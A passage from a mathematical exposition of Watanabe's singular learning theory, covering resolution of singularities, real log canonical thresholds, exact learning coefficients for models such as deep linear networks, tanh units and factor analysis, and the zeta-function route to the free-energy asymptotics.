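The lines s = 0, t = 0 and s = t now all pass through the origin. The other chart, u = s and v = st, gives f = s³(st² − 1) with total Jacobian s² and needs no further blow-up.

**Third blow-up.** Setting s = p and t = pq gives

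f = p⁶q³(q − 1), with total Jacobian p⁴q².

The lines q = 0 and q = 1 cross p = 0 at different points, so at most two factors vanish at any point. The remaining chart, s = pq and t = q, gives f = p²q⁶(1 − p) with Jacobian pq⁴, and the ratios are the same. Combining the three substitutions gives x = p²q and y = p³q². Substituting these back gives y² − x³ = p⁶q⁴ − p⁶q³, as expected.

Squaring f doubles its powers and leaves the Jacobian alone.

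| Where K vanishes in the new coordinates | Power in K | Power in the Jacobian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line added by the first blow-up | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Line added by the second blow-up | 6 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Line added by the third blow-up | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |
| The original curve | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

So λ = 5/12 and m = 1. The coefficient is lower at the cusp than at a smooth point on the curve, where it is 1/2. After only two blow-ups, all three ratios are 1/2, so stopping there would give the wrong λ.

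A scaling argument gives the same number. Near the cusp, the region where K ≤ ε extends to x of order ε^(1/6) and y of order ε^(1/4), so its area is of order ε^(5/12). Ignoring constants, that is 10⁻⁵ at ε = 10⁻¹², compared with 10⁻⁶ for a strip along a smooth stretch of the curve. For (y² − x^N)² with N ≥ 2, the same argument gives λ = 1/4 + 1/(2N). So λ is 1/2 for the crossing lines (N = 2), 5/12 for the cusp (N = 3) and 19/68, or about 0.28, for the curve with x¹⁷.

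### Different resolutions, same λ

A given K has infinitely many resolutions, but Watanabe notes that λ and m are the same for all of them. An unnecessary blow-up illustrates this. The function K = w₁² on the plane is already in normal crossing form, with λ = 1/2. Blowing up the origin anyway gives u² with Jacobian u in one chart and u²v² with Jacobian v in the other. The new line has ratio 1 and the old line keeps its ratio of 1/2, so the minimum, λ, is still 1/2. Benito and colleagues explain that the Jacobian term compensates for the extra vanishing that any blow-up creates.

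The larger ratios can also appear as exponents in the low-loss area. For w₁²w₂⁴, the area found earlier is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and its exponents are exactly the two ratios. For w₁², the area is 4√ε with no further term, so the ratio of 1 that the unnecessary blow-up created does not appear as an exponent.

Grulha studies which ratios appear in the volume's expansion and calls them the visible spectrum. The 2026 paper proves a converse to the classical results on volume. Given the full expansion as ε goes to zero, one can recover each exponent in turn, with its multiplicity and coefficients, without any resolution. The theorem covers a single complex analytic function, so it does not automatically carry over to Watanabe's real setting. It also requires the exact expansion, which an estimate from samples does not provide.

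### The factor of two

*Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) and Pepin Lehalleur's slides both give 5/6 as the threshold of the cusp. This agrees with λ = 5/12, because 5/6 is the threshold of y² − x³, while λ is the threshold of its square, and squaring a function halves its threshold. The function y² − x³ could not be a Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it is negative at some points.

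Papers on statistical models often do the same, because K is frequently comparable to a sum of squares f₁² + … + f_r². Geometers define a threshold for the collection f₁, …, f_r, and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* defines the local learning coefficient as half of this threshold.

Notation also varies between papers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) uses k where Watanabe uses 2k. Both get the same λ if they start from K, but a reader who puts one paper's k into the other's formula will be off by a factor of two. *On real log canonical thresholds* (Saito, 2007), a note written to answer questions from Watanabe, uses different letters from both.

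| Source | Power of the function | Power of the Jacobian | Ratio to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe | 2k | h | (h + 1)/(2k) |
| Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues | k | h | (h + 1)/k |
| Saito | m | a | (a + 1)/m |
| Benito and colleagues | a | k | (k + 1)/a |
| Jaudon | N | ν − 1 | ν/N |

The quickest way to tell whether a paper's number is λ or 2λ is to apply the paper's definition to a regular model with one parameter. The result is 1/2 if the number is λ and 1 if it is 2λ.

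Testing |f|^(−λ) for a finite integral, instead of |f|^(−2λ), doubles the threshold. For example, near zero in the complex plane, 1/|z|^(2s) has a finite integral when s is below 1, and 1/|z|^s has one when s is below 2. Grulha writes that the change halves the threshold, so specialists can get this wrong too.

### Real and complex thresholds

A blow-up also shows why x² + y² + z² has a real threshold of 3/2 but a complex threshold of 1, a difference unrelated to the factor of two. Set x = u, y = uv and z = uw. Then K = u²(1 + v² + w²), and the Jacobian is u². Over the real numbers, 1 + v² + w² is never zero, so the only ratio is (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2. Over the complex numbers, it vanishes at points such as v = i, w = 0. It then counts as another factor, with power 1 in K and power 0 in the Jacobian, so its ratio is (0 + 1)/1 = 1, which is the minimum.

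Saito proved that, in general, both thresholds are minima over the pieces of a resolution, but the minimum for the real threshold includes only the pieces that contain real points. The real threshold is therefore never smaller than the complex threshold, and it can exceed 1, which the complex threshold of a single function cannot. The two differ even for ordinary models. A regular model with ten parameters has λ = 5, while the complex threshold of a sum of ten squares is 1.

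The real and complex thresholds can differ even when both are below 1. In one of Jaudon's examples, (x² + y² + z²)², the real threshold is 3/4 and the complex one is 1/2. For x² + y², both thresholds are 1, but the multiplicity m is 1 over the real numbers and 2 over the complex numbers, where the function factors into (x + iy)(x − iy), giving two crossing lines. Using the complex multiplicity would wrongly add a log log n term to the free energy of a regular two-parameter model.

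Jaudon also shows that some general theorems about complex thresholds fail for real ones. In complex geometry, fixing one coordinate never raises the threshold at a point. But the real threshold of x² + y² + z² + w³ at the origin is 1, and fixing w = 0 leaves x² + y² + z², whose threshold is 3/2. Squaring both functions so that they could serve as K gives learning coefficients of 1/2 and 3/4. So freezing a parameter can raise λ. In this example, it also reduces the zero set from a surface to a single point.

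The "signs" in Jaudon's title refer to a finer pair of thresholds, one for the region where f is positive and one for the region where it is negative. The ordinary real threshold is the smaller of the two. For y⁸ + x⁴y² + x⁷, the thresholds are 5/16 on the positive side and 5/14 on the negative side, so the region where f is just above zero shrinks more slowly than the region where it is just below. K is never negative, so this refinement adds nothing to the definition of λ. It could be useful at saddles, where the local coefficient is undefined, though Jaudon does not discuss this use.

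### What a reader can skip

Reading or applying the formula doesn't require the proof of Hironaka's theorem. The proof establishes that a resolution exists, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe finding one explicitly as notoriously difficult and generally impractical.

The definition doesn't need schemes or cohomology either. Geometers use them in their papers to get results for spaces far more general than a region of parameters. Jaudon's paper, for example, defines its varieties as schemes and relates the thresholds to spaces of truncated power series, but a statistician can use its examples without the rest. Reading these papers requires translating only a few terms. A "log resolution" is the map g. A "divisor" is usually one of the hypersurfaces u_j = 0, and its "discrepancy" is the power of u_j in the Jacobian. "Birational invariant" means here that every resolution gives the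 same number.

Even blow-ups can sometimes be avoided. For a function of two variables, one can plot the exponents of its terms as points in the plane. These points determine a boundary called the Newton polygon. For the cusp y² − x³, the points are (3, 0) and (0, 2). The line through them meets the diagonal at (6/5, 6/5), and the reciprocal of 6/5 is the threshold, 5/6.

The shortcut can fail in unsuitable coordinates. For (y − x)², the polygon gives 1, but the correct value is 1/2, which it gives once y − x is used as a coordinate. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that finds suitable coordinates and always terminates. It computes the local threshold of any polynomial in two variables exactly, though being limited to two parameters is still a severe restriction. They released an implementation for the SageMath computer algebra system. They also applied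 the algorithm to small networks with polynomial activations and repeated weights, and found that λ can fall as the number of layers grows.

The calculation must include the Jacobian. Without it, the u² term for x² + y² would give 1/2, and a regular model with two parameters would appear to have the complexity of a model with one.

A reader also cannot stop at the first convenient chart, because another may give a smaller ratio. Let K = x⁴(x² + y²). The chart x = u, y = uv gives u⁶(1 + v²) with Jacobian u, so the ratio for u is 1/3. The chart x = uv, y = v gives u⁴v⁶(1 + u²) with Jacobian v. The ratio for v is 1/3, but the ratio for u is 1/4, so λ = 1/4. The first chart misses this smaller ratio because the vertical line x = 0, where K vanishes to fourth order, does not appear in it.

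## Which learning coefficients can be computed by hand?

For many small models, λ and m can be computed without a full list of charts. One can often replace K with a simpler function, because λ and m stay the same if the two functions are within constant factors of each other. Most of the remaining calculation uses two rules for functions of separate variables. The coefficient of a product is the smallest of its factors' coefficients, and the coefficient of a sum is the total of its terms' coefficients. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, also give the rules for multiplicities. In a product, the multiplicities of the factors that tie for the smallest coefficient add up, while in a sum, all the multiplicities add up, minus one for each plus sign.

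### Chains of single weights

The network y = abx has λ = 1/2 and m = 2 when the true function is zero. With M weights in a row and the same true function, y = a₁a₂⋯a_M x and K = ½(a₁a₂⋯a_M)². Each factor aᵢ² has λ = 1/2 and m = 1 by itself, so the product rule gives λ = 1/2 and m = M. Extra depth therefore changes only the multiplicity when the true function is zero. If the true function is y = x, the optimal set is smooth, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every depth.

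The multiplicity can matter a great deal at realistic sample sizes. If the weights run from −1 to 1 and we drop the factor of ½, the low-loss region at ε = 10⁻⁴ fills 1 per cent of the parameter space for one weight, 5.6 per cent for two and 32 per cent for four, although λ is 1/2 each time.

With four weights and a million observations, λ log n is 6.9 and (m − 1) log log n is 7.9, so the formula λ log n − (m − 1) log log n gives a negative penalty. The share of the prior with K ≤ 1/n is 8.7 per cent, and minus its logarithm is 2.4. The two results differ because the formula omits a bounded term. λ and m therefore describe how the penalty grows with n, but the formula can be badly wrong about its size at a particular n.

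### Tanh units

For a single tanh unit, y = a tanh(bx) plus noise, with a true function of zero, K is ½a² times the average of tanh²(bx). For bounded b, this average is within constant factors of b², so K is comparable to a²b² and again λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The mixture of two normal distributions with weight t and mean μ looks quite different, but its K is also comparable to t²μ², so the calculation is the same.

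A second unit makes the problem harder. The Taylor series of a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) contains only odd powers of x, and K is comparable to

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² + (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)².

Higher powers add nothing, because their coefficients are combinations of these two. For example, a₁b₁⁵ + a₂b₂⁵ equals (b₁² + b₂²) times the cubic expression minus b₁²b₂² times the linear one.

A scaling argument shows that λ is less than 1, the value suggested by the optimal set, whose pieces all have dimension two in a four-dimensional parameter space. Let a₁ and a₂ be of order 1 and let b₂ have size up to ε^(1/6). The linear condition then confines b₁ to an interval of length about ε^(1/2), and the cubic condition holds automatically, up to constants. The volume is at least of order ε^(1/6) · ε^(1/2) = ε^(2/3), so λ is at most 2/3. Watanabe obtained 2/3 as the exact value in 1999.

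Miki Aoyagi, a mathematician at Nihon University, has worked out many of the known coefficients. Aoyagi (2019), in *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection*, gives a formula that covers any number of tanh units with one input. For H units, one output and a true function of zero, it simplifies to

λ = (k² + k + H)/(4k + 2), where k is the whole part of √H.

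The multiplicity is 2 if H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise. As above, λ is 1/2 for one hidden unit and 2/3 for two. A network with a hundred hidden units has 200 parameters, so d/2 = 100, but λ is only 5. For networks with several inputs, the same paper gives exact values only up to four hidden units.

### Two 2×2 matrices

Now let y = ABx, where A and B are 2×2 matrices and the true function is again zero. K is comparable to the sum of the squares of the four entries of AB. There are eight parameters, so a regular model of this size would have λ = 4.

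The 2×2 matrices A and B can multiply to zero without either being zero. If both have rank 1, A has three free parameters. Each column of B must lie on the line that A sends to zero, which adds one parameter per column. This part of the optimal set therefore has dimension 5. The parts where A = 0 or B = 0 have dimension 4.

The largest part has codimension 8 − 5 = 3. At a typical point on it, K rises quadratically in the three directions that leave the set, so the local coefficient is 3/2. The global coefficient is the smallest local one, so it is at most 3/2.

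The tanh example shows that a crossing point could have a lower value, so these points need checking. Near any nonzero A, a change of coordinates turns A into a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and s, where s = 0 means that A has rank 1. K is then comparable to

‖b₁‖² + s²‖b₂‖²,

where b₁ and b₂ are the rows of B in the new coordinates. The first term has coefficient 1, because b₁ has two entries. When s = 0 and b₂ = 0, the second has the smaller of 1/2 and 1. The sum is 3/2, with m = 1. Exchanging A and B covers every point where B is nonzero.

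Only the origin remains. Blowing it up gives the same kind of function multiplied by u⁴, with a Jacobian of u⁷. The new ratio is 8/4 = 2, so the minimum stays at λ = 3/2. This is less than half of d/2, the value for a regular model with the same number of parameters d.

### Aoyagi's theorem for deep linear networks

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates Aoyagi's 2024 theorem for deep linear networks with any number of layers of any width. The network multiplies L matrices. Its layers, including the input and output, have widths H₁, …, H_{L+1}, and the true function is a linear map of rank r.

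Let E_s = H_s − r be the excess width of layer s. The formula uses a set of ℓ + 1 layers with the smallest excess widths. Every excess width in the set must be smaller than every one outside it. If S is the sum of the excess widths in the set, the set must also satisfy

S ≥ ℓE for every E inside it, and S < ℓE for every E outside it.

Let c be S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number, and let a = S − (c − 1)ℓ. Then

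λ = [r(H₁ + H_{L+1}) − r²]/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ ΣE²,

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1,

where the sum runs over the chosen layers. If any layer has an excess width of zero, λ is just the first term and m = 1. These values are for networks without biases. Adding biases to every layer increases λ by half the output width.

For the two 2×2 matrices with r = 0, all three excess widths are 2. So ℓ = 2, S = 6, c = 3 and a = 2, which gives λ = 36/8 − 12/4 = 3/2 and m = 1, matching the direct calculation. The formula gives λ = 2 and m = 2 if the true function has rank 1, and λ = 2 and m = 1 if it has rank 2. A single 2×2 matrix has λ = 2 whatever the rank of the true function, so adding the second matrix lowers λ only when the true function is zero.

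Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi started their project because they found Aoyagi's formula complicated. They showed that λ for deep linear networks is half the codimension of the optimal set. For a general analytic function, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ, as the two tanh units show, so they describe deep linear networks as "mildly singular". Their multiplicity formula omits the final + 1, which would make m zero for the 2×2 network. A multiplicity is at least 1, so Aoyagi's version is the one to use.

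They also proved that, for a true function of zero, the order of the widths does not affect λ. A network with widths 10, 1 and 10 and one with widths 1, 10 and 10 both have λ = 5, although the first has 20 parameters and the second has 110. A layer much wider than the others does not affect λ either. With widths 2, 100 and 2, the network has 400 parameters but the same λ as a single 2×2 matrix, which is 2.

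Aoyagi concludes that λ decreases as layers are added, and gives this as one reason deep linear networks are effective. But the decrease is limited. For layers of width 100 and a true function equal to zero, λ is 5,000 with one matrix, 3,750 with two, and 2,525 with 100 or more. If the true function has full rank, λ is 5,000 at every depth. Because these values are exact, deep linear networks have become a standard test for estimators of λ.

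### Other models with exact values

Aoyagi and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list most of the older results. Progress has been slow, usually one family of models at a time.

| Year | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Mixtures | Upper bounds |
| 2005 | Linear networks with one hidden layer | Exact values |
| 2005 | Naive Bayesian networks with a hidden variable | Exact values |
| 2010 | Normal mixtures in one dimension | Exact values |
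| 2011 | Directed trees with hidden variables | Exact values |
| 2013 | Restricted Boltzmann machines, which link a visible and a hidden layer | Exact values |
| 2024 | Deep linear networks | Exact values at any depth |
| 2025 | ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Reduction to linear networks |
| 2025 | Factor analysis | Exact values for typical true distributions |
| October 2026 | Item response theory | Exact values for the two-parameter logistic model |
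| November 2026 | Exceptional singularities of polynomial networks | Exact value or upper bound, depending on the type |

The ReLU result relies on each unit being linear on either side of its threshold. Aoyagi divides the inputs into regions and the hidden units into groups, then adds up the coefficients of linear networks for the groups. She also treats a softmax output, which converts scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between scores.

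Factor analysis explains the correlations among p measured quantities by k hidden factors. If the true distribution has r factors, with r no larger than k, *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* proves that typically

λ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)]/4, with m = 1.

For a two-factor model of ten measured quantities, λ is typically 10, 12.25 or 14.5 when the truth has zero, one or two factors. BIC would use 14.5 in all three cases. When the truth has no factors, each of the ten noise variances contributes 1/2 to λ, as in a regular model. Each of the 20 factor loadings contributes only 1/4, because the covariances depend on products of two loadings and K therefore has degree four in the loadings. The paper also finds special true distributions with smaller coefficients in the one-factor model.

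Item response theory uses statistical models to analyze answers to test questions. In its two-parameter logistic model, the log-odds of a correct answer are a(θ − b), where θ is the respondent's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong respondents from weak ones. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) gives the learning coefficient λ for every true distribution that the model can reproduce.

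Suppose one respondent answers 20 questions and every answer is a coin toss. With the respondent's ability fixed at zero, K is comparable to a sum of 20 terms a²b². Each term has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, so the sum has λ = 10 and m = 40 − 19 = 21. With 100 respondents, the model has 139 parameters, but coin-toss answers still give λ = 10, now with m = 1. If the probability of a correct answer varies between respondents on all 20 questions, λ rises to 69. This is 1/2 less than the value for a regular model with the same number of parameters, because one rescaling of the parameters never changes the predictions.

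Suzuki and colleagues also found that the local coefficient λ is (r + S)/2, where r is the rank of the Fisher matrix and S is the number of questions with a = 0 whose difficulty equals every respondent's ability. Half the rank therefore underestimates λ by S/2. Each such question behaves like a²b², whose second derivatives vanish at that point, so it adds nothing to the rank. These results apply when the number of respondents stays fixed and the whole test is repeated many times. Researchers usually add respondents instead, which the formulas do not cover.

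In a polynomial network, whose activation raises its input to a power, the set of functions that the network can compute may itself have a singular point, such as a node, where two smooth branches of the set cross. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* shows that λ does not fall at a node, though one might expect it to, provided that every parameter giving the function lies on a smooth branch. Each parameter belongs to only one branch, so a small neighbourhood of it does not contain the crossing.

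λ does fall at a cusp, where the derivative of the map from parameters to functions loses rank. If d now counts the parameters left after removing symmetries, and ρ is the reduced rank, then λ is at most (d + ρ)/4, compared with d/2 at a node. The geometry that matters is therefore that of the map from parameters to functions, and a picture of the functions alone can mislead.

### Newton polygons and an exact algorithm

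In his 2011 doctoral thesis, Shaowei Lin developed a way to read some learning coefficients directly from exponents. It works when K is comparable to a sum of squared monomials, where a monomial is a product of powers of the parameters. The exponents of each unsquared monomial give a point, and the Newton polyhedron is the smallest convex region containing these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal enters this region at (t, …, t), then λ = 1/(2t), and the multiplicity is the codimension of the face where it enters.

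The function a²b² is the square of a single monomial, ab, which has exponents (1, 1). The diagonal enters the region at its corner (1, 1), so t = 1 and λ = 1/2. A corner in the plane has codimension 2, so m = 2.

The method fails when terms can cancel. In the product of two 2×2 matrices, for example, the top-left entry a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ can be zero even when neither term is. Treating the terms in each entry as separate monomials gives λ = 2, but the correct value is 3/2.

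For polynomials in two variables, the algorithm that Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues developed handles cancellation by changing coordinates until it no longer matters. To find the threshold of f(x, y) at the origin, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw the Newton polygon of f and find the point (δ, δ) where the diagonal meets its boundary.
2. For each edge, take the terms of f that lie on it and set x = 1, which leaves a polynomial in y. If none of its nonzero roots has a multiplicity above δ, return 1/δ.
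3. Otherwise, some root b has a multiplicity above δ. It marks a curve y = bx^p near which terms cancel. Replace y with y + bx^p and start again. In some cases x and y must exchange roles.

The polygon alone fails for (y − x)², where δ is 1 and the edge polynomial (y − 1)² has a double root. Replacing y with y + x gives y², for which δ = 2.

Older versions of this method could run forever, for example on ((1 − x)y − x)², which vanishes on the curve y = x + x² + x³ + …. Each substitution removes one term of this series, and δ approaches 2 without reaching it. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved that fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x steps are enough, where d_x and d_y are the degrees of f in x and y. If a root's multiplicity still exceeds δ after that many steps, the algorithm returns one divided by that multiplicity. In this example the bound is 5 and the root has multiplicity 2, so the algorithm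 returns 1/2.

They applied the algorithm to networks that use the same 2×2 weight matrix in every layer, with entries θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁², θ₁² and θ₂². The true function was zero and the activation squared its input. For one to five layers, λ at the origin was 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. The one-layer value follows from the sum rule, since K is comparable to (θ₁ + θ₂)² + θ₁⁴, whose terms contribute 1/2 and 1/4.

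The later values are 3/4 divided by 3, 7, 15 and 31. These divisors are the degrees of the network's output in the entries of the repeated matrix. Every value they computed, including those for cubic and quartic activations, fits this pattern. The repetition probably explains the steep fall, because it makes K vanish to a higher order at the origin. By contrast, a chain of separate scalar weights has λ = 1/2 at every depth.

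### Why these methods stop short of a transformer

Even with two parameters, the polynomials soon become unwieldy. For a cubic activation and four layers, expanding the polynomial took 868 seconds and the algorithm took another 304. With five layers, the calculation did not finish within an hour.

With more parameters, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no general algorithm that avoids resolving the singularities. The best known bound on the running time of Hironaka's procedure for resolving them can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Complex geometers can instead find the complex threshold from the largest root of an auxiliary polynomial, the Bernstein–Sato polynomial. Saito showed in a 2007 note that the real threshold also corresponds to a root, but not always the largest, and nobody has a way to tell which.

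The exact results for larger models all depend on special structure. Deep linear networks have so many symmetries that changes of basis sort their parameters into finitely many types. Tanh units with one input produce a regular pattern of powers. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, combine attention, normalisation and nonlinear layers, and no comparable simplification is known for them. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer.

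The formulas also depend on the true distribution. Aoyagi's theorem requires the rank of the true map, and the factor analysis formula requires the true number of factors. Nobody can write down the true distribution of text written by people, so K is unknown and the geometric calculation cannot start.

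## How does Watanabe get from geometry to theorems about learning?

Watanabe's two main theorems hold whatever value λ has, so they also cover models for which nobody can calculate it. The first concerns the free energy. If some parameter reproduces the true distribution and a few technical conditions hold, then

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

Here O_p(1) is a random term that does not grow with n. The second theorem is about prediction. A Bayesian predicts the next observation by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior, and the generalisation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to that average. The expected generalisation error is λ/n plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

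Most of the proof concerns K and does not involve the data. Watanabe turns K into a function of a complex variable, uses that function's poles to find a density, and derives a free energy from the density. He brings in the random sample only after these steps.

### The zeta function

The zeta function of a model is

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral is finite whenever z has a positive real part. For negative z, K^z is infinite on the optimal set, and the integral converges only if little enough of the prior lies close to that set. Take K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, with φ = 1. Then

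ζ(z) = ∫ |w|^(2z) dw = 2/(2z + 1) = 1/(z + ½).

The integral diverges for real z ≤ −½, but the formula on the right is defined for every complex z except −½. This formula gives the only analytic extension of ζ to those points, called its analytic continuation. The extended function has a pole at −½, which means that it grows like a power of 1/(z + ½) near that point. The exponent is the order of the pole, which is one here.

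For K = a²b² on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, again with φ = 1, the double integral splits into two copies of the same calculation:

ζ(z) = [2/(2z + 1)]² = 1/(z + ½)².

The pole is still at −½, but its order is now two. So λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Normal crossing form reduces every other case to this one. In each chart, the integrand is a positive function b(u) times a product of the powers |u_j|^(2k_j z + h_j). If b is constant, coordinate j contributes a multiple of 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1), which has a pole at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Coordinates with equal ratios have poles at the same point, and the orders add. If b varies, its Taylor series adds higher powers of u_j, which only create poles further to the left. The leading contributions from different charts are all positive, so they cannot cancel. The largest pole is therefore −λ, with order m, and every pole is a negative rational number.

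This also explains why different resolutions give the same λ and m. The definition of ζ involves only K and φ, so its poles cannot depend on the charts.

There is a second way to continue ζ, which avoids charts. For K = w², differentiating w^(2z+2) twice gives (2z + 2)(2z + 1) w^(2z). If the prior vanishes smoothly at the ends of the interval, integrating by parts twice then gives

ζ(z) = 1/[(2z + 2)(2z + 1)] · ∫ K^(z+1) φ″(w) dw.

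The integral on the right converges for z above −3/2, so one step moves the boundary of convergence one unit to the left. Repeating the step extends ζ to the whole plane. An identity of this kind exists for every analytic K, and the polynomial in it is, up to a constant factor, the Bernstein–Sato polynomial. Watanabe's 1999 paper continues ζ this way.

### From poles to a density

The next step groups parameters by their value of K. Let v(t) be the density of the prior at level t, which is the derivative of the volume V(t). Physicists would call it the density of states. Since every parameter at level t contributes t^z to the zeta function,

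ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt.

This integral is the Mellin transform of v, and one can invert it. The inversion rests on a formula that anyone can check with calculus:

∫₀¹ t^z · t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) dt = (m − 1)!/(z + λ)^m.

A pole of order m at −λ therefore corresponds to a term in v(t) proportional to t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1). For a²b², v(t) is exactly t^(−1/2) log(1/t), and integrating it from 0 to ε recovers the area 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). For w₁²w₂⁴, the zeta function has simple poles at −1/4 and −1/2, and v(t) = 2t^(−3/4) − 2t^(−1/2). The pole nearest zero gives the largest term for small t.

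In these two examples the poles determine v completely. In general, subtracting the leading poles from ζ leaves a remainder, and Watanabe has to show that it decays for large |z|. Otherwise the remainder could affect v(t) as much as the poles do.

The density counts the parameters at level t but does not locate them, and the random part of the proof depends on their location. Watanabe therefore writes v(t) = ∫ δ(t − K(w)) φ(w) dw, where δ is Dirac's delta function, and expands δ(t − K) for small t. The delta function is a Schwartz distribution, which has meaning only inside an integral. In resolved coordinates, the expansion is t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) times a fixed measure. This measure is supported on the part of the optimal set where all m coordinates with the smallest ratio are zero.

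For a²b² this part is just the crossing point, so almost all of the low-loss region lies near it as ε approaches 0. But the region concentrates there slowly. At ε = 10⁻⁴, only 18 per cent of it lies within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates, and at ε = 10⁻⁸ only 55 per cent does.

### From the density to the free energy

If the sample behaved exactly like its average, the penalty in the free energy would be minus the logarithm of

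Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ e^(−nt) v(t) dt.

The second integral is the Laplace transform of v. The factor e^(−nt) leaves only levels t of about 1/n, so one substitutes t = s/n. For a²b² this gives

Z(n) ≈ n^(−1/2) ∫ s^(−1/2) e^(−s) (log n − log s) ds = √(π/n) (log n + 1.96).

Taking minus the logarithm gives ½ log n − log log n plus a bounded term. For n = 10,000 and a uniform prior, which has density ¼ on this square, the penalty is 3.01, compared with 9.45 for the regular function w₁² + w₂² on the same square.

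The same substitution shows that, for any λ and m, a density proportional to t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) leads to a Z(n) proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), which gives both logarithmic terms in the theorem.

### Adding the data

For one observation x, let f(x, w) = log [q(x)/p(x|w)]. Its mean is K(w), and its average over the sample is a random function, Kₙ(w). The free energy is exactly

Fₙ = nSₙ − log ∫ e^(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

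so the remaining problem is to replace K with Kₙ.

For the average free energy, the 1999 paper does this with two inequalities. Jensen's inequality shows that the average penalty is at most −log Z(n). For the other direction, let A be the largest value of √n |Kₙ − K|/√K over all parameters. Then

nKₙ ≥ nK − A√(nK) ≥ ½nK − ½A².

The noise can therefore lower the penalty by at most ½A², plus the effect of replacing n with n/2. Halving n changes λ log n by λ log 2, which is a constant, and Watanabe proved that A² has a bounded mean. After subtracting nSₙ, the average free energy is therefore λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, to within a constant.

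This short argument does not use a resolution directly. The 1999 paper uses Hironaka's theorem to calculate λ and m. A resolution is needed to find the distribution of the bounded term or to handle prediction in the same way.

Write u^k for the product u₁^(k₁)…u_d^(k_d), so that K = (u^k)² in a chart. The key claim is that f contains one factor of u^k:

f(x, g(u)) = u^k a(x, u),

where a is analytic in u. Dividing f by the square root of K then causes no trouble on the optimal set. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls this the standard representation. It gives

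nKₙ = n(u^k)² − √n u^k ξₙ(u), where ξₙ(u) = (1/√n) Σ [u^k − a(Xᵢ, u)].

The regression y = abx with a true function of zero shows what these symbols mean. Setting a = √2 u₁ and b = u₂ gives K = u₁²u₂². For noise ε,

f = u₁u₂ (u₁u₂x² − √2 xε),

so a(x, u) is the expression in brackets. On either axis u₁u₂ = 0, and ξₙ is √2 times the sum of xᵢεᵢ divided by √n. The central limit theorem makes this a normal variable with variance 2. Watanabe shows that the variance is 2 on the optimal set of every realizable model.

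The ordinary central limit theorem applies to one value of u at a time. The integral over the posterior involves all values of u at once, so Watanabe needs a version for random functions, which comes from the theory of empirical processes. It shows that ξₙ converges weakly to a Gaussian process ξ, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Weak convergence means that the probability distribution of the whole function ξₙ approaches that of ξ.

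Combining this limit with the expansion of δ(t − K) gives

∫ e^(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) × ∫∫ t^(λ−1) e^(−t + √t ξ(u)) dt du*.

Here t stands for nK, du* is the measure on the most degenerate part of the optimal set, and ξ includes the sign of u^k. Taking minus the logarithm turns the first factor into the λ and m terms and the double integral into the O_p(1) term.

### Where relatively finite variance comes in

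The factorisation of f can fail. Relatively finite variance rules this out by requiring, near the optimal set,

E[f(X, w)²] ≤ C · K(w) for some constant C.

Since K = (u^k)², the bound means that f/u^k has a finite second moment even where u^k is zero. An analytic function can satisfy that only if it is divisible by u^k. In *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, Watanabe (2010) introduces an equivalent idea, called the "renormalizable condition", and notes that the factorisation needs both this and the resolution.

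A realizable model always satisfies the condition. The mean of e^(−f) under the true distribution is the integral of p(x|w), which is 1, so K is the mean of f + e^(−f) − 1. For small f this is about ½f², so K is about half the second moment of f. The condition also holds when the true distribution lies outside the model, if the best parameter is unique and K grows quadratically in every direction away from it. It can fail only when the model is singular and cannot reproduce the true distribution.

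Watanabe gives a one-parameter example of failure. The true distribution is a standard normal in the plane, centred at the origin. The model is a normal with the same variance and mean (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance of this mean from the origin is 1 + a⁴, so a = 0 gives the best fit, and K, measured from its minimum, is ½a⁴. But for small a, f is about −ax, with a second moment of about a². Changing a therefore changes the predictions at first order but their average accuracy only at fourth order. The ratio E[f²]/K is about 2/a², which grows without bound as a approaches 0.

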